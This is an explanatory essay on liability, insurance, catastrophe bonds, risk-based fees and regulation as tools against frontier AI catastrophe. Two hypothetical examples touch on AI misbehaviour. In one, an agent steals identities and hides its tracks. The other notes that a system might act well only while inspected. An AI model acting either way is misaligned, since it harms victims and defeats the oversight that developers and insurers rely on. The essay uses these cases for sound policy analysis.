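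The other reply is that jury awards only need to be right on average. A company that bases its decisions on the average award will behave the same way whether every jury awards the right amount or half award too much and half too little. This holds only if the company can pay the high awards. Suppose the true *N* is $1.5 trillion, and half of all juries would award $300 billion and half $2.7 trillion. The average award is correct, but a company worth $1.75 trillion would pay either $300 billion or $1.75 trillion, an average of about $1 trillion. Judges who cut the largest awards would lower the average further.

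An American jury following existing law could also arrive at a surprisingly low figure. If punitive damages stand in for the compensation that people could have claimed after a catastrophe, the jury must work out what that compensation would have been. Most states award nothing for the victim's own loss of life, and extinction would leave no bereaved relatives, so the compensation for a quick and painless extinction would logically be zero, as Weil pointed out on AXRP. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of the argument would accept such an absurd result, but would like states to amend their statutes to prevent it.

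### Lawyers or safety research

Trout's remaining practical objection is that punitive damages are an indirect and noisy signal to companies. A company that expects a huge award against it might consider a strong legal team a less risky investment than safety research.

A company would probably invest in both lawyers and precautions. Suppose it expects to pay $116 billion, and good lawyers would reduce that by 10 percent. The lawyers would be worth almost any fee, but a precaution that halves the risk would still save the company $52 billion, compared with $58 billion without the lawyers. If the lawyers could persuade judges to remove 99 percent of the award, the same precaution would save only about $600 million. Trout's objection therefore depends on how much of such an award would survive an appeal.

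### Limits under American law

Current law would allow very little of this proposal. American courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which is harder to prove than negligence. Weil already expects claimants to struggle to prove even negligence against an AI company. Weil would remove the requirement and allow punitive damages even under strict liability, because a risk can be too large for ordinary damages to cover, whatever the company's state of mind.

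State courts could make this change, but Weil does not expect them to, noting that they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, who are far more prominent than Weil. Many judges and scholars think punitive damages exist to condemn bad behaviour, and on that view it makes little sense to punish a company that was not reckless. Trout adds that the change would affect all of tort law, not just cases about AI.

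A state that dropped the requirement would still be bound by the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking property without due process of law. Three Supreme Court decisions set the main limits on punitive damages.

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama man had bought a new car without knowing that BMW had repainted it. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court struck down the reduced punitive award, which was still 500 times the compensation. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm or potential harm to the claimant, and what civil penalties the law imposed for similar conduct.

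In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages, on top of $1 million in compensation, against an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against one of its customers. The Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), where a smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. A jury may consider those injuries only when it judges how reprehensible the company's conduct was.

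The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation in Weil's drug trial and about 580 times in the extinction example. If a court allowed only nine times the compensation, the claimant with $2 million of harm would receive $18 million in punitive damages instead of $1.16 billion. The company would pay $1.8 billion in all, about 1.5 percent of *N*.

The Supreme Court has left some room for higher ratios. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage if it had succeeded. In *State Farm* it accepted that an especially bad act that does little economic harm might justify a higher ratio, which is close to Weil's idea of a near miss. Oregon's highest court upheld the Philip Morris award again, at 97 times the compensation, and in 2009 the Supreme Court let that decision stand.

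The rule about other victims is a harder obstacle for Weil's proposal. In *Philip Morris* the Court explained that the potential harm it had allowed for was harm to the claimant, but nearly all of *N* is potential harm to other people. For a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, each claimant's share of the $116 billion is $14.20.

Weil suggests that a statute might satisfy much of the Court's concern, because companies would know in advance what they could owe. Fair notice was an important part of the reasoning in *BMW v. Gore*. But *Philip Morris* rests largely on the unfairness of punishing a company for injuries to strangers whose cases it cannot contest, and advance notice does not solve that problem. A civil penalty that the state collects after a near miss might work better. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the state could justify the penalty by the danger to the public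 instead of the danger to one claimant.

Legislation also has an advantage in timing, because a court cannot announce a rule until a suitable case arrives, and by then companies may already have made the decisions the rule was meant to influence. But Weil said on AXRP that statutes that make it easier to sue "almost never happen", because most tort reform makes it harder. Weil hopes that a future scare about AI might change this, since requiring companies to pay for harm is a milder demand than a ban.

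American punitive damages would also be difficult to collect from a developer whose assets are abroad, because many foreign courts refuse to enforce them.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler version, which he called "Foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that people lose control of it. Under the fixed formula described in AXRP's discussion, after an AI system does harm, the court would check for a list of features that might let AI kill everyone, such as whether the system had improved itself. Each feature present would multiply the damages.

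If each feature tripled the damages and a system had five of them, the company would pay 3⁵, or 243, times the harm. For the $10 million drug trial, that would be $2.43 billion, which is close to the $2 billion in Weil's example only because of the numbers chosen here. With three features the company would pay $270 million, and with eight, about $66 billion.

Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. With a checklist, they would not have to estimate the probability of extinction, and companies could work out roughly what they might owe. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary because it gives every feature equal weight. Many features are also matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system that improved itself slightly should count. The damages would also be only loosely related to the risk the company had taken.

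Weil's formula is meant to calculate the right quantity, expected harm, but it requires figures that nobody can yet estimate well. A jury could plausibly answer the questions in Hanson's formula, but the resulting number has no clear connection to the expected harm. On AXRP, Weil was open to a compromise if researchers found a simple formula that closely followed the true risk. A legislature could then write that formula into law and leave juries only the easier questions. Weil did not think such a formula existed yet.

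### Weil's proposal since 2024

Weil has kept the main parts of the proposal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a July 2025 interview, Weil again argued for punitive damages after near misses. Harvard (2026) advertised a talk in February at which Weil would propose combining them with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance is partly for companies that would ignore the threat of punitive damages because they think the risk is close to zero. Ramakrishnan lists the paper under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and gives its publication date as 2027.

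The legislation Weil has worked on is much narrower. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 and has worked on similar legislation in New York. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the same conduct by a person would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

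Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and many people doubt that an AI system can intend anything. Under the bill, if a jury would infer an intention from a person's conduct, it would presume the same intention from similar conduct by an AI system, and the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

As Weil describes it, the bill would help the volunteers in the drug trial win compensation from the developer, but it would not charge the developer for the catastrophe the same system might have caused.

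## Pooled insurance, catastrophe bonds and the state as insurer

A court that charges a company for a near miss still cannot collect more than the company owns. Insurance, industry pools, catastrophe bonds and state guarantees add other people's money, which helps victims until it runs out. These arrangements make the company more careful only if it pays less for coverage when it takes more care.

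### Compulsory insurance

The simplest fix is to require liability insurance for dangerous work. American states already require it for drivers and for companies that transport hazardous waste. The company pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays victims up to the policy's limit. Above that limit, victims can collect only from the company's own assets.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, works out when compulsory insurance reduces risk. Without insurance, someone with $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm has an expected loss of $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so they have more reason to ask whether the activity is worth it.

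The effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. Cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person $100 on average, but it takes $500 off the premium of an insured person if the insurer observes the precaution. If the insurer cannot observe care, carelessness doesn't raise the premium, and the policy covers damages the customer would otherwise have paid. Compulsory insurance then generally makes people less careful. The state might do better to require a minimum amount of assets, although that would also keep out some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks.

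The same thing happens with the company that has $200 billion and a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It refused a $3 billion precaution that would halve the chance, because the precaution saved it only $2 billion. If the law made it insure the $800 billion it could not pay, an insurer that could see the precaution would cut the premium from $16 billion to $8 billion, and the company would take the precaution. If the insurer couldn't see it, the premium would be the same either way and the company would still refuse.

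Nobody sells an $800 billion policy, and the largest known AI policy is for about $300 million. A law that required more cover than insurers offer would in effect ban the activity. Compulsory insurance is more practical for particular uses of AI, as *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends. Compulsory insurance worked for the Texas oil drillers, where the sums were small and insurers could look up a driller's safety record.

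### The American nuclear scheme

In 1957 private insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for no more than $60 million, and manufacturers did not want to build reactors without more protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065. The act divides the cost of an accident into layers.

| Layer | Who pays | When they pay | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor's own policy | Private insurers | After the accident, out of yearly premiums | $500 million |
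| Industry charge | The operators of all 95 or so reactors | After the accident, in instalments | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | After Congress acts | None set |

Operators buy the first policy from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of private insurers. If an accident did $5 billion of harm, the policy would pay the first $500 million and the operators would share the rest, at about $47 million per reactor. They would pay over two years, because the law limits payments to about $25 million per reactor a year. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the operators' combined maximum at about $13 billion, which is consistent with the lower charge that applied until 2023. The policy and the operators' payments together now cover up to about $16.3 billion, including a 5 percent surcharge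 that the law allows.

The operators owe nothing above that sum. Under the act, Congress will take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but the act sets no money aside. The Fukushima accident cost about $105 billion, not counting the cost of dismantling the reactors. After an accident of that size, Congress would have to provide about 85 percent of the money or leave victims unpaid.

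The scheme has had one serious test, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so other operators have never had to contribute.

The limit on liability is a subsidy, because operators do not pay for the risk of harm above it. The size of the subsidy depends almost entirely on how likely a very large accident is. If an accident like Fukushima has a 1-in-100,000 chance per reactor per year, not having to cover the $89 billion of harm above the limit is worth about $890,000 a year per reactor to the operator. If the chance is one in a million, it is worth $89,000. Published estimates vary even more widely. Dubin and Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, Heyes and Liston-Heyes reduced that to $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000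 in 2008.

Trout and colleagues point out that the government has made a modest profit, since it collected fees from operators and has had to pay out very little. This is weak evidence that the scheme costs taxpayers nothing, because anyone who insures against a rare disaster makes money until the disaster happens.

### Whether nuclear insurers made reactors safer

ANI sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual, owned by its customers. It covers the operators' own losses, such as damage to a plant, and requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. In one case Trout describes, a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive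 and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Nuclear insurers also judged the danger well when they had little data. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that in the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. For 95 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident about every four years, and the government's implies one about every 210 years. Trout says the insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right and the government's did not.

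Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90 percent, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. They probably deserve some, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had seen an accident destroy a reactor worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the credit may also belong to the industry's institute, which is not an insurer. The overall record does not show how much each factor contributed.

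The liability rules give an operator little reason to be careful, because the operator that causes an accident pays the same industry charge per reactor as everyone else. But the charge does give every operator a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. This makes operators more willing to accept inspection by competitors, and it may be the most useful part of the scheme for AI.

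### The terrorism backstop

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew from terrorism cover, which affected the rest of the economy. Banks often require borrowers to insure against terrorism, so builders without cover could not get loans, and Trout and colleagues report that major construction projects stopped. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by having the federal government reinsure them.

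Under the present terms, the government helps once an attack causes insured losses of more than $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums on the relevant policies. The government then pays 80 percent of the remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay more, and Congress decides what to do about losses above that amount.

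Insurers pay nothing in advance for this cover. The government can recover some of its money later through a surcharge on everyone's commercial insurance, whether or not they took precautions. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and say there is evidence that it has made people take less care. The programme is also hard to withdraw. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that amendments that would have made insurers bear more of the risk failed during the latest debate over renewal.

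The federal terrorism insurance programme expires on 31 December 2027, according to RER's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. On 8 December 2026 the House of Representatives passed an extension to 2034 that the Senate had already approved, and sent it to President Trump to sign (Hemenway 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

The backstop covers only events that the government certifies as terrorism, so it could apply if terrorists used AI in an attack, but not if an AI system caused a disaster by accident. The government also requires insurers to estimate their losses in hypothetical attacks, which would be easy to copy for AI. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. It would provide no cover, but insurers might discover that hundreds of their policies depend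 on the same model.

### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

Trout would adapt the nuclear rules to catastrophes that are large but still insurable. A frontier developer would be strictly and exclusively liable for them, so victims could sue only the developer, not the hospital that used the model or the software firm that adapted it. Insurers could then use all their available money to cover a few developers instead of holding some back for others who might be sued over the same disaster. The law would cap the developer's liability and require insurance.

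Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can be made to pay, so Trout argues that a legal cap well above that amount does not weaken the incentive to be careful. He adds that raising the cap far beyond, say, $200 billion would probably lead companies to do less rather than take more care. That figure is now out of date, because Anthropic, valued at $1.75 trillion, could pay damages above such a cap unless the disaster had already destroyed nearly 90 percent of that value.

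Insurance would also correct for overconfidence. The developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, but its premium would be based on the insurer's estimate instead of its own.

Insurers often do little to make their customers safer, because an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and one that insists on inspections may lose customers to a less strict competitor. Trout expects neither problem here, because the risks are so large that insurers would have to pool their money, as they do for reactors, and a developer would have no other insurer to turn to.

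In December 2025 Trout turned this into a more general test of when insurance reduces harm. Despite moral hazard, insurance can make a company safer if two conditions hold. The company must already be taking too little care, for instance because it is judgment-proof, is racing its competitors or expects a government rescue. The insurer's inspections and prices must also increase the company's care by more than the cover reduces it. Insurance is most likely to improve safety for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because customers already punish a company whose product hurts them.

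By that test, requiring developers to carry some insurance against everything would achieve little, because they could buy cheap policies for routine claims or use captive insurers of their own. Trout would therefore confine the requirement to catastrophes and bar captives. If developers did not form the mutual he favours, the government could force insurers to offer the cover through a joint company like ANI, probably at a higher price. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026), Dattani, Trout and a third colleague at their AI insurance company expect a mutual to enforce safety standards, have members review one another's accidents and pay for shared research.

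A mutual of AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool, so each would owe more. A $100 billion claim divided among 95 reactors is about $1 billion each, but among five developers it is $20 billion each. This would give the developers a strong reason to watch one another, but each would have to find $20 billion just after an AI disaster, when customers may be leaving all of them and governments may be shutting down their models. Reactors can usually go on selling electricity after an accident somewhere else. The developers would also have to let competitors, or inspectors whom their competitors help to choose, examine their most valuable secrets.

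If the members kept most of their value, a mutual might cover losses in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody has shown that developers would pledge that much. Trout and colleagues think coverage for ordinary businesses that use AI agents could reach billions of dollars per customer by 2030, but they expect the largest risks to need a mutual, catastrophe bonds and a government guarantee as well.

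### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Developers could also raise money from investors before a disaster by selling catastrophe bonds, as Reti and Weil propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to investors and keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If no disaster meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, before the bonds end, the investors get their $100 million back. If one does, some or all of the money goes to pay claims and the investors lose it. The bonds pay nothing above $100 million, but up to that limit they are more reliable than an insurer's promise because the money is already there.

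Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger for the bond. It could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but might take years. It could pay when a specified, measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission. That is fast, but the events that mark a catastrophe are difficult to list in advance. Or it could pay when industry-wide losses from AI pass a certain total, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all developers. They suggest combining triggers, so that a measurable failure moves the money into a locked account and a court later decides who receives it.

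They estimate the price from bonds that cover storms and earthquakes. If investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year, and want four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so uncertain, the coupon is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover at those rates. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if governments required the bonds.

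The coupon is also meant to signal risk. Independent assessors would score each developer's safety, and developers with worse scores would pay a higher coupon. Investors would then trade the bonds, and the price would reflect how great they thought the danger was. Reti and Weil argue that even a failure to sell any bonds would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers admitted.

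That signal would be hard to interpret. A 12 percent coupon implies an expected loss of 2 percent a year if investors want an extra return of five times the expected loss, but 4 percent if they want only twice the expected loss. Investors might refuse the bonds because they think AI is dangerous, or because they cannot understand the contract. Trout and colleagues object that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so somebody would still have to inspect the developers and estimate the risk before investors could price a bond sensibly.

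The cost is also too small to change much by itself. On $100 million of cover, the difference between a 10 percent and a 14 percent coupon is $4 million a year, which is very little for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A poor safety score, if made public, might hurt the company more than the higher coupon.

### Can insurers tell who is careful?

Mutuals, compulsory policies and bonds all need someone who can tell careful AI developers from careless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers mostly won't be able to make this distinction, because they could not make it for cyberattacks.

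Cyber insurers lacked data, since most companies did not have to report attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. The data they had went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They judged customers' security by long questionnaires, from which they could learn that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing. By Shavell's reasoning, insurance weakens care under these conditions.

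Insurers did not learn much from their own claims either. The lawyers they sent to manage an attack sometimes preferred that nobody record which safeguards had failed, in case the victims sued. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that AI insurers will also reduce their customers' liability without reducing the danger, except where harms are frequent and visible, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require a few effective measures, such as a second proof of identity at login. AI should in some ways be easier to assess than nuclear power was, because an insurer can attack a model thousands of times to see how it fails, which nobody can do to a reactor. Even crude premiums have some effect. If an insurer charged by the computing power a developer used, the developer would pay more for using more, even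 though being careful wouldn't lower the premium.

The two sides are partly talking about different markets. Cyber insurers compete for many thousands of customers, and few insurers could afford to send engineers to each one. An insurer with five customers and $100 billion at stake could keep a team of specialists at every developer. Trout's nuclear examples, which he says even sceptics accept, come from that kind of market. But testing a model shows only what it does in the tests, and a system that recognized an inspection might behave well until it ended. Reactors can't do this, so the insurers' good estimate for reactors is an encouraging sign that they can price accidents, but less encouraging for pricing the risk from a system that deceives its developers.

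Allen's four proposals of September 2026 deal with a different part of the market. Allen wants the government to help build a healthy AI insurance market, chiefly so that businesses will adopt AI faster.

### A fee for each training run

For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, Trout proposes that the state act as the insurer. Before training a model above a certain size, a developer would have to pay the government a fee based on the risk. In return, the government would promise to pay for the damage if a disaster happened.

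Nuclear operators once paid the government a similar fee, set at a fixed rate multiplied by the reactor's power, so an operator could lower it only by building a smaller reactor. Trout wants a fee based on the actual danger. He would estimate that danger by surveying experts, including the developers, who know the most about their own models but would have an obvious reason to lie.

His answer is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

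Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a model has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a particular disaster. Thirty say yes, and each predicts that 40 percent of the group will say yes. Seventy say no, and each predicts that 10 percent will say yes. The method takes the geometric mean of the predictions for each answer, so the predicted shares for yes and no need not add up to 100 percent. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, using base 2 in this example.

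| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 15% | +1.0 |
| No | 70% | 80% | −0.2 |

If each point is worth $10,000, everyone who said yes gains about $10,000 and everyone who said no loses about $2,000. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Saying yes looks like the best choice for everyone only once the result is known. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. An expert who believes the answer is no, and expects 90 percent to agree, would calculate an average score of about +0.06 for saying no and −0.2 for saying yes. An expert who believes the answer is yes would expect to score better by saying yes. Both expect to score best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to do the same.

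A developer has more at stake than its score, since a lie that cut its $10 billion fee by 1 percent would save it $100 million. Trout would therefore either make the rewards very large or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. In the second case, its answers would affect only its competitors' fees, which it would not want to lower. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone who colluded.

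The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but their answers will still be wrong if they all share a mistake. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing, and no test can compare its answers with the true frequency of a disaster that has never happened.

The fee must also depend on what each developer does. Trout suggests basing it on the computing power used in training, with survey questions about models of a given size. If five similar developers paid the average rate and one halved its risk, the average would fall by only 10 percent, and so would that developer's fee. To reward that developer properly, the survey would need separate questions about each company's models, and the experts would need to know enough about those models to answer.

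Some of the money would go back into safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more to projects that several of them supported. Under the formula Trout adopts, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing, but if four developers gave $1 million each, it would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

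### What still works against extinction

The table sets the most that each arrangement could pay against the number of deaths it would cover at $14.2 million each.

| Arrangement | Most it could pay | Deaths covered |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known AI policy | $300 million | 21 |
| First AI catastrophe bonds | $350–500 million | 25–35 |
| AI catastrophe bonds after growth | $3–5 billion | 210–350 |
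| Nuclear insurance and industry charge | $16.3 billion | 1,150 |
| Terrorism backstop | $100 billion | 7,000 |

A government can pay much more, because it can tax and borrow after the disaster. Congress approved about $5 trillion in relief during the COVID-19 pandemic. A state guarantee could therefore compensate people for a disaster costing trillions of dollars, if the state survived it. No insurance pool, catastrophe bond or state guarantee can compensate anyone for human extinction, and Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against it too.

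Insurance also gives no incentive to reduce the risk of extinction. Premiums are paid in advance, but insurers set them according to the claims they expect to pay. An insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it has no reason to charge for the risk, and one that did would lose customers to one that didn't. Bond investors would also ignore the risk, because if everyone dies, an investor who bought the bond is no worse off than one who kept the money in a bank. A catastrophe bond could therefore sell at a low coupon even if extinction were quite likely. Reti and Weil hope that the safety standards attached to the bonds would make extinction less likely as well. This is possible, but it would not be possible to tell from the bond's price whether they had.

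Trout's fee avoids this weakness because its size does not depend on anyone paying a claim. If experts put the risk of extinction from a training run at 1 in 10 million, the fee would be a ten-millionth of $116 quadrillion, or $11.6 billion. A precaution that halved the risk would immediately save the developer $5.8 billion. The developer would minimize *x* + *p(x)H*, with all of *H* included, and would pay the fee before an extinction could leave no one to collect it. A founder who thought the risk was zero would also have to pay, since the fee is based on the experts' estimate.

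Above a certain risk, the fee would stop the training. If releasing a model added $17.5 billion to a company's value, the company would not pay a fee larger than that, and the fee passes that amount when the risk exceeds about 1 in 6.6 million. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI as a whole at several percent, so a government that accepted their estimates would set fees nobody could pay. The fee might also stop some models whose benefits to the public exceeded the risk, unless the government subtracted those benefits from it.

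Without a possible payout, the fee is hard to distinguish from a tax. Trout says it could be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activities impose on others. A government can collect a tax without a victim, proof of causation or a court that survives the disaster, but it must know about a training run in advance and be able to stop a developer that has not paid.

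## Liability beside safety regulation

A government that can stop a training run until the developer pays a fee can also stop it until the developer takes particular precautions. This is safety regulation, in which officials set rules, check whether companies follow them, and punish those that don't, even if nobody has been harmed. Regulators act while the company still has money and the courts are still open, so they avoid the main weakness of liability. Many dangerous activities, such as aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production, are subject to both liability and safety regulation (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*).

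### Shavell's test

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine which method suits an activity better:

- Who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which works well if the company understands the danger better than officials do.
- Whether the company could pay for the harm. If it couldn't, the threat of damages is too weak, and a safety rule can make up the difference.
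- Whether anyone would sue. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to justify a lawsuit.
- What each method costs to run. Courts spend money only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike.

Two factors usually favour liability: companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and legal costs arise only after an accident. But the case for regulation is stronger when a company could not pay for the harm it causes or might never be sued for it. Shavell concluded that American law broadly followed this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

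Liability and regulation can also work together. Take two blasting firms, one with $200,000 in assets and the other with $1 million, that each risk destroying a $1 million house. Under strict liability, the poorer firm spends nothing on care and the richer one spends $40,000. Suppose a regulator knows enough to require $20,000 of precautions, but not enough to see that another $20,000 would be worthwhile. The table gives the cost of care plus expected harm.

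| | Firm with $200,000 | Firm with $1 million | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100,000 | $55,000 | $155,000 |
| Rule alone | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Rule and liability | $60,000 | $55,000 | $115,000 |

The rule makes the poorer firm take basic care, and liability makes the richer firm do more than the rule requires.

### The test applied to frontier AI

AI developers know far more about their models than any official does. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organisations that test models independently, and that these testers depend on the developers for access. Some of these founders probably still own shares in their old employers. An injured person might therefore struggle to find an expert witness, and a regulator would have similar trouble hiring staff.

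This favours liability, but only if developers look for dangers and judge them accurately, and the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that liability may leave the boldest decisions to the companies that most underestimate the risk. Suppose five companies could each earn $1 billion by releasing similar models, and each release would do $2 billion of expected harm. If four estimate the harm correctly and one puts it at $500 million, that one will release its model. A safety rule would bind all five companies, regardless of their estimates.

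Ramakrishnan illustrates ability to pay with a developer that has $5 billion, might cause a $200 billion disaster, and can choose among three sets of precautions.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to everyone | Company's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
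| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society as a whole, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the company a significant incentive to do better. This is true if a court would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable care, because the company could then spend $50 million on them and owe nothing. But if the court would insist on the comprehensive precautions, the company saves $140 million by taking only the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. It would comply only if it had more than $30 billion in assets. A regulator that could shut the company down could require the comprehensive precautions whatever the company's assets.

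Ramakrishnan points out that liability can make a company in trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has already done harm and expects a $60 billion judgment, which would leave its shareholders with nothing. A rushed release has a one-in-five chance of adding $30 billion to the company's value. If the release succeeds, the shareholders have $20 billion left after the judgment is paid. If it fails, they lose nothing more, so they favour the release even if it might hurt many more people.

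The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Weil expects victims to trace harm from AI more easily than harm from climate change, where nobody can link a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. This is plausible for a cyberattack by an identifiable model, but van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone who loses a bank password to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI. They also warn that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be "enormous" or "indeterminate", so some victims of a very large disaster might lose even against a company that could pay.

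Shavell shows in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts save money because they examine a company's care only after harm has occurred, which also lets them examine it in more detail. This saving matters less for frontier AI developers than for drivers, because there are only a handful of developers and millions of drivers. If inspecting the developers cost $1 billion a year, the inspections would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay or loss of useful models is probably a bigger drawback of regulation than its administrative cost.

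The factors therefore point in different directions, and their weight changes with the size of the harm. When a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the developer's better knowledge and the limited harm from waiting favour liability. When a disaster would bankrupt the developer, its inability to pay matters most, because better knowledge does little good if the company has no financial reason to use it.

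### Supporting role or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, chiefly because damages cannot make a company guard against harm that would cost more than its assets. They still want tort law to fill the gap until regulation exists. They would keep it afterwards because an industry can lobby one agency more easily than courts in fifty states, and because courts can judge each case on its facts when the rules are behind the technology.

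Liability also strengthens safety rules. Victims can use a company's breach of a rule as powerful evidence of negligence, and even a company that follows every rule may have to pay if a careful company would have done more. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal weight, because American courts consider what is reasonable and not merely what is common. In 1932, for example, a court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

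This partly answers Weil's doubt that courts would require more than established safety techniques. Ramakrishnan goes further, arguing that a court could find it careless to release a model at all if too much danger remained after every known precaution. But this would change what a company does only if the company expected such a ruling.

Weil's reply, published in August 2024, gives liability the central role. Its best argument is that regulators can require only the precautions they know about, and nobody knows how to make AI safe at every level of capability. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does has a reason to look for new precautions. Weil also expects some regulations to be too strict and others too lax, so that they hold back more innovation than liability would for the same gain in safety. If AI benefits people who don't pay for it, Weil would subsidise the useful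 work instead of excusing developers from paying for harm.

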